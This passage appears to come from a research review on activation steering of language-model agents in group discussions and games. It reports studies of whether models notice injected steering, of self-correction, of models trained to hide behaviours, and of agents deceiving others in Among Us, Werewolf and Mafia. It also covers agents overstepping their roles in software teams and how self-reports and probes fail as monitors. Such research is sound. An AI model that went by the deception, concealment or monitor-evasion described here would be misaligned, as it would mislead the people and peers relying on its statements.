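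Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed their predictions on eleven language models. They show that the steering strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so a strength that suits one message may be too high for the next. At extreme strengths, a real model's next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt. An agent steered that hard would be completely fixed, as in the averaging models, but its messages would be unintelligible.

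In Bas and Novak's tests, steering produced much less relevant and coherent answers than prompting did. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 across all steered trials, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence averaged 49, compared with 88. If these averages include the strongest settings, the damage at a sensible k is smaller. Still, an agent whose answers drift off the question will not respond to its peers' arguments.

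How much steering a trait can take is hard to predict. When Bas and Novak varied k, personas and formatting habits reached the highest trait scores, but in their final comparison personas scored only 67.1, far below personality traits. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector worked (correlation −0.05). Using more examples helped, and for a vegan persona it allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

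### What else changes in the text

Adarsh and colleagues measured how steering changes the way a model argues. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B towards and away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. Another model compared each steered answer with its unsteered counterpart on 15 features, scoring each feature as absent (0), moderate (1) or strong (2).

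Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and feature, 424 (86%) showed a statistically significant change. Each test covered hundreds of questions at eight steering strengths, and even small changes could be significant, so the direction of a change is more informative than its significance. Ambiguity rose in 94% of tests, contradiction in 91%, metaphor in 76% and repetition in 61%, although the first three remained fairly rare in the text. Use of evidence fell in 49% of tests and rose in 33%, and formality fell in 46% and rose in 30%. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen and shallower in Llama and Gemma.

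The scoring model agreed only moderately with a human rater, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Perplexity, a standard check of text quality that measures how surprising a text is to a language model, would miss most of these changes. Its correlation with any feature never exceeded 0.38.

Side effects like these could change how peers respond, whatever trait the vector represents. An agent that contradicts itself may lose influence, as Moscovici's wavering confederates did. If it gives less evidence, its peers have less reason to change their minds. Ambiguity might raise or lower its influence, as hesitant phrasing did in Zhu and colleagues' tests. An odd metaphor or repeated phrase could also alert a peer that something is wrong with the speaker.

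As a remedy, Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector that pushes one of the affected features back. They tested it on answers where steering had moved a feature from one end of the scale to the other. The second vector restored the original score in 78% of cases, and the answer kept the intended behaviour in about 93% of these. It removed unwanted features more reliably than it restored lost ones such as depth of reasoning, which it brought back only 63% of the time. A person checked 484 of the successful corrections and found defects, mostly repetition, in about a quarter of them.

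Even an imperfect correction can serve as a control. The experimenter can run the steered agent with and without the second vector and compare how far its peers shift. If the peers shift further when the second vector restores the agent's use of evidence, for instance, poor arguments were limiting the agent's influence.

### Strengths chosen in chat

Experimenters usually choose k by asking a model single questions, but the steered agent has to work in a long exchange. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested a similar change of setting by giving the same models about 200 requests, both in ordinary chat and as agents that reason, call dummy tools and read the results over several turns. Some steering vectors induced refusals and others suppressed them. The table shows the midpoint, the strength at which steering had half its full effect.

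| Model and effect | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, induced | 4.8 | 5.9 | +21% |
| OLMo 2 7B, suppressed | 17.9 | 12.4 | −31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, suppressed | 17.0 | 6.2 | −64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, induced | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Gemma 3 12B, induced | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, induced | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1% |

The fitted maximum effect was almost the same in both settings, but most midpoints shifted. Three models needed less steering as agents, and Llama seemed to need more. The change for Qwen2.5 3B was not statistically significant, and neither was Llama's under a stricter rule about which steering strengths to include.

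Comparing the agent and chat settings at a single steering strength would have been misleading. In each of the five cases that Pinto checked at multiple strengths, the effect was larger in the agent at some strengths and smaller at others. For example, when Pinto induced refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, the effect in the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another.

Pinto excluded another result, for induced refusals in OLMo, because the text had become mostly incoherent. At k = 30 the steered agent showed nearly the full effect, but only 23% of its answers were coherent. At k = 43, 1% were coherent and the effect had vanished. A curve fitted through these points suggested that the agent needed far more steering than the chat model, although the agent's response had reached the halfway point at a lower strength. Experimenters should therefore record coherence at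 every strength they test.

There is no reliable way to calculate in advance how much more or less steering a model will need as an agent than in chat. The agents' activations were 9–14% smaller than in chat, so a vector of the same length was relatively larger. This could help explain why some models needed less steering as agents, but not why Llama needed more. Before testing Gemma, Pinto publicly predicted that it would need more steering as an agent, but it needed less.

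A discussion with peers is also a different setting, and its context grows with every message, so the effect of a constant k could drift from round to round. To check for this, the experimenter can save transcripts from early and late rounds, have the agent write the next message from each one at several strengths, and rate how strongly each message shows the trait.

### Does the agent notice?

A model computes its later activations from the ones the experimenter altered, so it could in principle detect the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "bread".

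At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. It did so before writing anything about the word, so it couldn't have worked this out from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

These models had been told about the test. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, adding a vector raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injection. In a normal discussion, nobody asks the steered agent this question, so it probably reports injections even less often.

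A steered agent may believe that it chose the steered words itself. Lindsey asked models for the first word that came to mind, wrote an unrelated word into the transcript as their answer, and then asked whether they had meant it. They usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey added the word's vector to their activations before the answer, they more often claimed the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the answer did not have this effect. In a group, the vector is active before every word the steered agent writes, so the agent will probably defend its messages if a peer questions them.

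*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports a more extreme case in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. An internal edit made the models confidently misstate the user's request in their written reasoning. Ordinary steering did not reproduce this, because no tested layer or strength changed the text's topic while keeping it coherent.

### How a model comes to report an injection

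Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced such reports to a two-stage circuit in Gemma 3 27B:

1. Just after the layer with the added vector, a very large number of features respond to it. Each prefers certain directions and responds more as the vector gets stronger.
2. These features suppress a smaller set of "gates" in later layers, which otherwise push the model to answer "No".

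If the gates are suppressed enough, the model can answer that it detects something. Resetting the gates to the values they have without the vector cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' steered values into runs without a vector made the model report an injection up to 25% of the time.

Naming the injected word depends on mostly different, later parts of the model than detecting the injection does. This fits the results of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026). The open models tested in that paper could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify it, and they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

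The ability to detect an injection comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues had versions of OLMo from each training stage, and the ability first appeared after the stage that teaches the model to prefer one answer over another.

Models can also detect steering more often than they normally report it. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at one steering strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A vector trained to encourage reports of steering raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, without false alarms.

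The format of the conversation also affects how accurately the model reports injections. The model still detected them, without false alarms, when the prompt swapped the speakers' roles or omitted the roles. When the prompt presented the exchange as a story or a dialogue between named characters, the model reported injections that had not happened. Group discussions often label speakers by name, so an agent's reports about its own state may be unreliable there.

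### Training models to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that seven open models detected injected concepts at most 8.1% of the time before special training. After training, the best one, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training and named 71.2% of them. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3%. None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none.

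Detection depends sharply on strength. In Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 0% at k = 0.5 to 56% at k = 1 and 94% at k = 2. Signal detection theory predicts a threshold like this. If activations normally vary between prompts with covariance Σ, the signal-to-noise ratio of a vector v is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = k\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

So a vector is easiest to detect if it points in a direction in which the model's activations rarely vary.

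The trained models had learned to recognise particular kinds of vectors. Gemma correctly ignored 94% of random vectors of the same length. It detected less than 10% of injections when the researchers used a method that produced vectors with little overlap with the training vectors. The training vectors represented individual concepts, so a model trained this way might miss a vector for a personality trait.

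This training made models easier to steer towards a wrong answer, raising the success rate by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a general knowledge test and from 82.8% to 13.0% on maths problems.

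Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that a model's report that it is being steered and its answer depend on separate computations, so detecting the steering vector does nothing to cancel its effect. To make models resist steering, developers might have to train them to answer correctly while being steered.

### Altered activations or altered text

A model that reports an injection may only be detecting that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tests this by adding a third kind of trial, which leaves the activations unchanged and instead includes a statement in the prompt that the model is obsessed with some concept.

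Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B distinguished injections from normal trials at above-chance rates, as Claude had. But when "injected thought" and "nothing" were the only options, they often labeled the obsession prompts as injections too. When Singh and colleagues added "altered text" as an option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish altered activations from altered text.

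This makes an agent's self-report a poor test of whether someone has steered it. It doesn't prove that the models lack access to their internal states, and Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach them the difference. An unsteered peer might also report an injected thought after reading enough strange messages, so experimenters who ask about injections should ask every agent in both the steered and the unsteered runs. They should wait until the end of the run, since asking makes detection more likely.

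An ordinary agent is therefore unlikely to report moderate steering unless someone asks. The steering is still detectable, because the information is present in the activations and training or a different prompt can bring it out. The evidence comes from older models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, date from 2025 and did best overall, so current models may notice more.

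### Correcting itself mid-message

An agent can correct the effects of steering without knowing their cause. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical tasks while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it with a vector for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, said that it had made a mistake, and started again. Its second explanation was much better but still included an irrelevant law of optics.

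Llama 3.3 70B restarted like this in 7.4% of answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the final attempt was better than the first. The other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, corrected themselves successfully less than 1% of the time. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed an agent that returned to the topic without saying so.

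Restarts were most common just below the strength at which the first attempt scored an average of 30 out of 100. Weaker steering caused fewer obvious errors, and stronger steering left the model too incoherent to recover. Instructing Llama to get back on track after noticing a digression raised its restart rate to 31.7%. Ordinary instructions to stay on topic or check for mistakes might have a similar effect, so experimenters should keep them out of the steered agent's prompt.

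The text written under steering seems to trigger the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama the beginnings of steered answers and let it continue. The copy restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. In the same comparison, the steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about 50% of its corrections succeeded. The model could therefore recognise the problem by reading what it had written, but the active steering vector made the problem harder to fix.

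After a restart, Llama resisted the steering better than having on-topic text to continue would explain. With the steering vector still on, answers written from scratch scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance. Answers that continued an on-topic passage written without steering scored 30.4, while text Llama wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. The wording of the correction may have helped, or the restart may have engaged other internal processes. Switching off 26 internal features linked to self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter.

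### What a correction does to the experiment

If a steered agent takes back its position in the middle of a discussion, its peers read both the steered view and its withdrawal. They may then treat the agent as unreliable, or drop the view because an ally has abandoned it, as Asch's participants did. The agent is no longer acting as a consistent minority, even though the steering vector may be as strong as before.

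If an agent writes ten messages and each has an independent 7.4% chance of a restart, about 54% of runs will contain at least one restart. The restart rate is probably lower when steering for personality traits, since those vectors don't necessarily take the agent off topic. It may be lower still for the small models used in many steering experiments.

Discarding the runs with a correction would bias the comparison. Unsteered agents rarely correct themselves, so nearly all the discarded runs would be steered ones, and probably those in which steering had distorted the text most. Suppose half the steered runs contain a correction, and the peer shift is 0.02 in those runs and 0.10 in the rest. The average effect of steering is 0.06, but discarding the runs with a correction would raise the estimate to 0.10. The main analysis should therefore include every run and report how many contained a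 correction.

Setting k to 0 midway could make a retraction more likely. The agent would then read its old messages with normal activations, much like the unsteered copy of Llama that continued steered answers. But that copy was finishing a single answer about an unrelated topic. In Jang and colleagues' debates, agents instead tended to keep the positions from their own earlier turns. Whether the agent retracts or persists may depend on whether its old messages look like mistakes or like ordinary opinions. Replacing those messages with neutral text in the agent's own context, as described earlier, would remove both influences.

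## Experiments with steered agents in games and group discussions

A complete experiment would steer only one agent in a live group and compare the other agents' beliefs with those in matched runs. As of December 2026, no published study seems to do all of this. Some studies steer every agent, and others leave the steered agent with no other agents to talk to. The closest study steers two agents among unsteered ones but records only who wins.

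### Honest impostors

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with Among Us, a game in which two impostors secretly try to kill the other players, the crewmates. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or by voting out the impostors after a discussion. Language models played all the roles, and the impostors usually lied.

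The researchers steered both impostors towards honesty and left the crewmates unsteered. On Llama 3.3 70B, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 80% with one steering method and to 95% with another. It also rose on Qwen3.6-27B. The honesty vector came from 50 scenarios unrelated to the game. In each, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and either admitted it or covered it up.

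Both methods intervene only when the activations look dishonest. Let v̂ be the honesty direction, scaled to length 1, ρ the position of a token's activations along it, and m the boundary between the honest and dishonest examples. If ρ is below m, the two methods change the activations as follows:

$$\text{target method: } h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat{v} \qquad \text{mirror method: } h' = h + 2k(m-\rho)\,\hat{v}$$

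The target method moves the activations to a fixed position s on the honest side. At k = 1, the mirror method reflects them across the boundary, so a token 1 unit below the boundary ends up 1 unit above it. At k = 4, the strength the researchers chose for honesty on Llama, the same token ends up 7 units above.

The target method resembles the fixed agent of the averaging models more closely than ordinary steering does. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the peers have said, while the target method returns dishonest-looking activations to the same value however far the conversation has moved them. But it fixes them along only one direction at one layer, so the agent's stated position can still change.

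The 95% win rate is harder to interpret than the 80%. Herbster and colleagues attribute both increases to honesty, arguing that these methods don't measurably harm the model's abilities. But in their own tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the target method lowered Llama's accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%, while the mirror method lowered it to 78.9%. Impostors that play badly would also lose more often. The result on Qwen supports the honesty explanation, since the target method preserved that model's abilities.

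A crewmate win doesn't show that the crewmates changed their minds. Impostors steered toward honesty might give themselves away in discussion, but they might also stop killing, which could let the crewmates finish their tasks without suspecting anyone. Applying the vector only during discussions would isolate the effect of what the impostors say. The experimenter could also privately ask each crewmate, before and after every discussion, to estimate the probability that each player is an impostor.

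In another test, the same researchers measured how often an unsteered investigator agent could uncover a hidden behaviour in a model trained not to confess it. The investigator found the behaviour in 83–91% of cases when it could sample answers from the model steered towards honesty, compared with 42–44% without steering. With an older honesty-steering tool, it succeeded in 35–39% of cases. Steering one model can therefore strongly affect what another concludes. But unlike a peer in an ordinary discussion, the investigator was looking for this information and could use steering as a tool. Learning a fact about the steered model is also different from becoming more honest.

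### One steered assistant and one unsteered user

Herbster and colleagues also had a steered assistant talk to an unsteered copy of the same model, which played the user. In 20 conversations of five turns, the user asked about failures that the assistant had instructions to hide. In 40 conversations of ten turns, the user played a distressed person seeking support, and the assistant had instructions to be dismissive. Steering made the assistant more honest or more compassionate throughout than unsteered assistants with the same prompts.

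This set-up already has one steered agent, one live peer and an unsteered comparison. The researchers scored the assistant's messages but not the user's. Rating whether the distressed user sounded calmer with the steered assistant would make this a small version of the complete experiment, though the instruction to act distressed might limit how much the user could change.

The conversations also suggest that ordinary steering may be a poor choice for long discussions. When the researchers used it to add the compassion vector to every token, the share of repeated four-word phrases within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. Repetition rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method. In a long experiment, peers might therefore react differently to a steered agent in later rounds because its writing has deteriorated.

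Where the experimenter applies the vector matters even more. The table shows Qwen3.6-27B's scores, out of 100, when prompted to be dishonest or dismissive.

| Trait and steering method | Vector on all tokens, including the prompt | Vector only on tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, ordinary steering | 80 | 45 |
| Honesty, target method | 66 | 47 |
| Honesty, mirror method | 54 | 39 |
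| Compassion, ordinary steering | 71 | 60 |
| Compassion, target method | 77 | 58 |
| Compassion, mirror method | 78 | 58 |

Without steering, the model scored 31 for honesty and 20 for compassion. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt tokens weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts writing. In a group, steering these tokens could also weaken the peers' objections. Steering only the agent's own tokens avoids this but may need a higher k. The difference might be smaller for an agent whose prompt doesn't oppose the steering.

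### Steering every agent in a group

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* tests whether reducing sycophancy keeps a group's conversation varied. Three copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked for 200 rounds without a set topic, all steered with the vector that had reduced sycophancy bias by 58%. The researchers turned the text of each ten-round interval into a vector e<sub>t</sub> that represents its meaning, and measured how far the conversation had moved from its first interval:

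$$D_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_1)$$

In unsteered groups, this distance rises at first and then levels off. Neither steering nor any of the twelve other remedies the researchers tried reliably increased it. In their longest unsteered conversations, the last 500 of 1,000 rounds averaged only 0.19 from the first ten, on a scale where 0 means the same direction of meaning.

Sycophancy therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason these conversations stop exploring new subjects. A model talking only to itself levelled off too, which suggests that peers may not be necessary. But with only three steered runs, a moderate effect of steering could have gone unnoticed. D<sub>t</sub> is also a poor measure of agreement between the agents, because three agents that argued about the same subject for 200 rounds would score low without ever agreeing.

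Steering every agent can also help a group work together. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, studied software teams in which agents take on another agent's job, for example when a code reviewer rewrites the code instead of commenting on it. For each role, they subtracted the model's activations without the role's instructions from its activations with them. They also trained a small classifier to estimate the probability p that the agent was overstepping its role. At each token, the steering was

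$$h' = h + k\,p\,v$$

so an agent that kept to its role received almost no steering. The table compares this method with three others on 1,200 software tasks. ChatDev and MetaGPT are two systems for running such teams, here with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B respectively.

| Method | ChatDev: tasks with overstepping | ChatDev: total cases | MetaGPT: tasks with overstepping | MetaGPT: total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
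| Role instructions only | 42.7% | 987 | 25.3% | 423 |
| Examples added to the prompt | 25.9% | 389 | 18.8% | 261 |
| Second model checks, agent tries again | 15.3% | 257 | 15.3% | 203 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 196 | 19.3% | 247 |
| Steering | 7.8% | 132 | 7.8% | 114 |

Compared with role instructions alone, steering raised the quality score of the finished software by 10–11% and made the teams 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast.

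Yang and colleagues note that one agent's overstepping can spread along the chain of work, because later agents read what it produced. The 987 cases in ChatDev are compatible with this, because they were concentrated in certain tasks. They affected only 43% of the tasks, compared with about 56% if they had been distributed at random. Either one case led to another, or some tasks made overstepping more likely. Steering only the first agent in the chain and counting how often the others overstep would help decide between these explanations.

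### Games without another player

Most experiments that steer a model in a game have no other player. The model reads a description of the game and makes one choice. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Qwen2.5-7B received 100 dollars and decided how much to give to "Agent 2", who existed only in the prompt. It gave 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 when steered towards altruism at k = 3.

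Steering away from altruism reduced gifts slightly as far as k = −2, but with stronger negative steering they rose again. An experimenter who wants a selfish agent should therefore check its choices at several strengths, and might need a separate vector for selfishness.

Steering also affected the model's words and choices differently. In a game where the model had earlier caused Agent 2 to lose 100 dollars, raising k from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating of its answers but increased its compensation payment by only half. The model also decided how much money to entrust to a partner that had betrayed it. As k rose with a forgiveness vector, its answers sounded more forgiving, but it sent less money, often around 30 dollars, and described this as a careful way to rebuild confidence.

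A live partner would have read the forgiving message and received the smaller payment. To find out which influences the partner, the experimenter could show some partners only the message, some only the payment, and some both. Recording only the tone of the steered agent's messages would miss the conflict between the message and the payment.

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) took a similar approach to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round has four possible outcomes, so three rounds have 4³ = 64 possible histories. Chojnacki showed Gemma-2B every history and measured the probability that it would defect in the fourth round. He tested 2,339 features extracted by a second network, steering with one at a time. Without steering, the average probability of defection was about 55%. Positive steering with a feature related to sacrifice lowered it to 22%,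 and negative steering raised it to 69%.

The prompt called cooperation "green" and defection "blue", and steering the features for these colour words also strongly changed the model's choices. Steering can therefore change what a model does in a game just by making one word more likely. The experimenter can detect this by swapping the labels, since a real change in cooperativeness should persist after the swap.

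In live play, even a partner that simply copied the steered agent's last move would respond to these changes. If the average probabilities stayed the same, the partner would defect 22% of the time with one direction of steering and 69% with the other. This would look like a peer shift of 47 percentage points, although the partner has no attitudes that could change. To find out whether cooperativeness had spread, the experimenter would have to pair the partner with a new player afterwards, as in the trades between untrained agents in Hsing and colleagues' Sugarscape world.

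Live games would also need many repetitions. In a preliminary test without steering, Chojnacki had the larger Mixtral 8x7B play against opponents that chose at random. Even with the same prompt and an opponent that never defected, its defection rate ranged from almost zero in some games to more than 60% in others.

Fan and colleagues' gambling and ultimatum tasks had no live partner either, since the ultimatum offers were written into the prompt. In the gambling task, the researchers gave the model six worked examples and varied how many showed a choice to gamble. The prize at which the model started gambling stayed between 97 and 101 regardless. Asking the model to reason first made it more cautious, raising that prize to about 140. It would therefore be hard to use prompts like these to create several levels of risk-taking at which to measure peer shifts.

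A vector designed for live interaction might work better than one built from isolated answers. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) builds a negotiation vector from pairs of contrasting texts and chooses its strength using 100 sales negotiations from the Craigslist Bargains collection. Huh and Mohapatra, in *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, instead learn the steering from records of agents interacting, and report better social and strategic performance in a set of cooperative and competitive games. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* likewise found that learned steering methods tend to balance intended effects and side effects better than methods without optimisation. But a vector learned from interaction may combine several habits that help an agent win, which would make it harder to tell which habit influenced its peers.

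### Steering what an agent expects of others

An agent can be generous because it is altruistic or because it expects generosity in return. *Persona Vectors in Games* separates these motives with a second vector, built from scenarios in which the model predicts what others will do. This vector changed predictions about Agent 2 more than the altruism vector did, so the model seems to represent its own generosity partly separately from that of others. An experimenter could use the two vectors to test whether peers respond differently to a trusting agent than to an altruistic one.

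However, steering an agent's expectations may not change its behaviour much. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) steered three models towards a different belief about another player and checked whether the models' choices moved closer to those they made when that belief was true. In simple games with two actions, where the belief concerned an opponent's strategy, this happened in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. In a poker game, gpt-oss-20b was at chance level. The models were also at chance level in The Chameleon, a game of hidden identities, but the researchers attribute this to a poorly constructed vector.

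Several language models played the poker and Chameleon games, but the test measured only the steered player's next action, so it is unknown how other players would have responded.

Putting the same belief into the prompt changed the models' choices more than having it only in their activations, although neither reliably earned them more points. The models also made poor use of beliefs they already held. In the simple games, they would have earned more about 95% of the time by playing the best reply to the belief readable from their activations. Anyone studying how distrust spreads should therefore first check that an agent steered towards distrust acts on it.

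These experiments also suggest a better way to measure influence on the peers. In four of five tests, a probe (a small classifier) that read the model's activations recovered hidden facts about the game more accurately than asking the model did. If the peers are open models, the experimenter could use a probe alongside the belief question to detect when the steered agent's message has affected a peer's activations but not its answers.

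The timing of steered messages may also matter. In Llama 3.1 70B, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to read from the activations, and the middle moves were the hardest. The models also updated their beliefs less accurately as games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared the changes in belief with the changes expected under probability theory, and in the simple games the correlation for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10. An agent steered from the first round might therefore have more influence than one steered only from the middle onward, even if both send the same number of steered messages.

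### What is still missing

The table shows how the main experiments differ from the complete one.

| Experiment | Steered agents | Live unsteered agents | Outcome measured in the unsteered agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues, Among Us | Both impostors | The crewmates | Whether they won |
| The same researchers, conversations | The assistant | One simulated user | None |
| The same researchers, hidden behaviours | The model under investigation | The investigator | Whether it found the behaviour |
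| *Semantic Collapse* | All three | None | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Every role in the team | None | None |
| Sobotka and colleagues, poker and The Chameleon | The player about to act | The other players | None |
| *Persona Vectors in Games*, Chojnacki, Fan and colleagues | The only player | None | None |

Papadopoulos and colleagues would belong in the last row, since their steered models could send messages but no other agent received them.

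Among Us could supply most of what is missing if the experimenter steered only one of the two impostors. If one honest impostor had half the effect of two, the mirror method would raise the crewmates' win rate from 49% to about 64.5%. Detecting this rise at two standard errors would take about 80 games per condition. Asking the crewmates about their suspicions should take fewer games, because a change in probability carries more information than a win or a loss.

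The unsteered impostor would be the most interesting peer because, unlike the crewmates, it has a strong reason to lie. If it lied less alongside an honest partner, the partner's honesty might have spread to it. But it might also stop lying because its partner had already exposed it. To rule this out, the experimenter could compare only the statements it made before the exposure, or let it play another game with a new, unsteered partner.

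## Whether the other agents notice and resist

A peer can suspect that someone has altered another agent, disagree with what that agent writes, or keep its own belief unchanged, and these don't always go together. In Qian's debates, most agents disagreed with a challenger's message that opposed their position, but the message still weakened that position slightly. The experimenter has to measure all three responses to find out whether peers resist a steered agent.

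### Measuring suspicion, disagreement and movement

After each round, the experimenter can make three copies of a peer's context and ask a different question in each, so that no answer affects the conversation or another answer. In the first copy, the peer rates how likely it is that someone has altered each of the other agents. In the second, it rates how much it agrees with the steered agent's last message. In the third, it answers the usual belief question, and the experimenter compares its answer with the one from the unsteered run.

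*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) studies belief changes in Werewolf and asks about the players' beliefs only after each game ends, so the questions cannot affect how they play.

The experimenter can measure the false-alarm rate by also asking peers in the unsteered runs whether other agents have been altered. Suppose peers give the steered agent a suspicion score above 0.5 in 30% of cases, and its unsteered replacement in 20%. Steering then accounts for only 10 percentage points. The experimenter can also check how often a peer in a group of six rates the steered agent as the most suspicious of the other five. Chance alone would give 20%, and this rate does not rise when a peer becomes suspicious of everyone.

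A peer shift that is not statistically significant does not prove that the peers resisted. With the standard error of 0.024 from the earlier example, a measured shift of 0.02 is compatible with a true shift anywhere from −0.03 to 0.07.

### Finding a hidden opponent

Hidden-role games test suspicion directly, because some players have a secret reason to mislead the rest. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with eight language-model players, two of them werewolves. After each public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players privately judged whether it was.

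According to the paper, 71–73% of the players' accusations of deception were correct, but a player accusing at random would have been right almost as often, because speakers labelled about 70% of their own statements deceptive. The published counts imply that players flagged 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of honest ones. The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers' side won 10.

Players were also more suspicious of the Seer and the Doctor, who are on the villagers' side, than of the werewolves. Average suspicion was 53% for werewolves, 55% for the Seer, who secretly learns one player's role each night, and 61% for the Doctor, who protects one player each night. These figures are rough, since another part of the paper puts suspicion of the Doctor at 44–46%. The Seer and the Doctor often hold back what they know. If that is what makes players suspicious, they may overlook a steered agent,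 which has no secret to keep.

A steered agent might seem evasive to its peers. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that impostors in 1,100 games of Among Us deceived others mostly through ambiguous statements rather than outright falsehoods. Steering made text more ambiguous in nearly all of Adarsh and colleagues' tests, so peers could mistake this ambiguity for deception.

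*SocialGym* (2026) compares players' votes in six hidden-role games with random voting among the remaining candidates. Detection rates are hard to interpret without this baseline, because a random vote is more likely to pick a werewolf when few players are left.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, simplified the baseline by reducing Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, to one decision. A detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso tries to avoid arrest, and an uninformed villager has to choose between them. Villagers running on Grok 3 Mini chose correctly 85.7% of the time, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. An agent's stated suspicion can also be a poor guide to what it does. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4 villager wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest her.

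Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games with ten models and found that a short formula predicts p, the mafioso's chance of winning:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d)$$

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. On combinations of models not used to fit the formula, its squared error was 77% lower than if it had always predicted 50%.

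Costa and Vicente describe v as the ability to detect deception, but a villager with a high v tends to follow the more convincing speaker, honest or not. If the detective is more convincing by one unit, raising v from 0.5 to 2 lowers the mafioso's chance from 38% to 12%. If the mafioso is more convincing by one unit, the same change raises it from 62% to 88%. Peers with a high v would likewise tend to reject a steered agent that argues badly but follow one that argues well.

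An agent may vote correctly without having detected anything itself. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Werewolf game in which trained villagers repeated their Seer's speech word for word and voted out a werewolf. In a different game that the training had not covered, the hidden opponent copied another player's accusation, and all five players voted against an innocent one. Suspicion can spread through a group like any other belief, so the experimenter should record each peer's suspicion before anyone voices an accusation.

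### When nobody expects an impostor

Players in these games know from the rules that someone is trying to mislead them. A peer in an ordinary discussion has little reason to suspect this, so it should need stronger evidence before concluding that another agent has been altered. For example, suppose a peer flags 80% of altered agents and 10% of normal ones. If half of the agents it judges are altered, 89% of its flags are correct, but this falls to 7% if one in 100 is altered.

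Games also give some players inside information that a steered agent's peers lack. A detective, for example, may know for certain who is lying.

To test how much expecting an altered agent matters, the experimenter can warn all agents in half of the pairs of runs that one of them may have been altered. The warning has to appear in both the steered and the unsteered run of a pair, because it will probably also cause false alarms.

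### Recognising bad advice and following it

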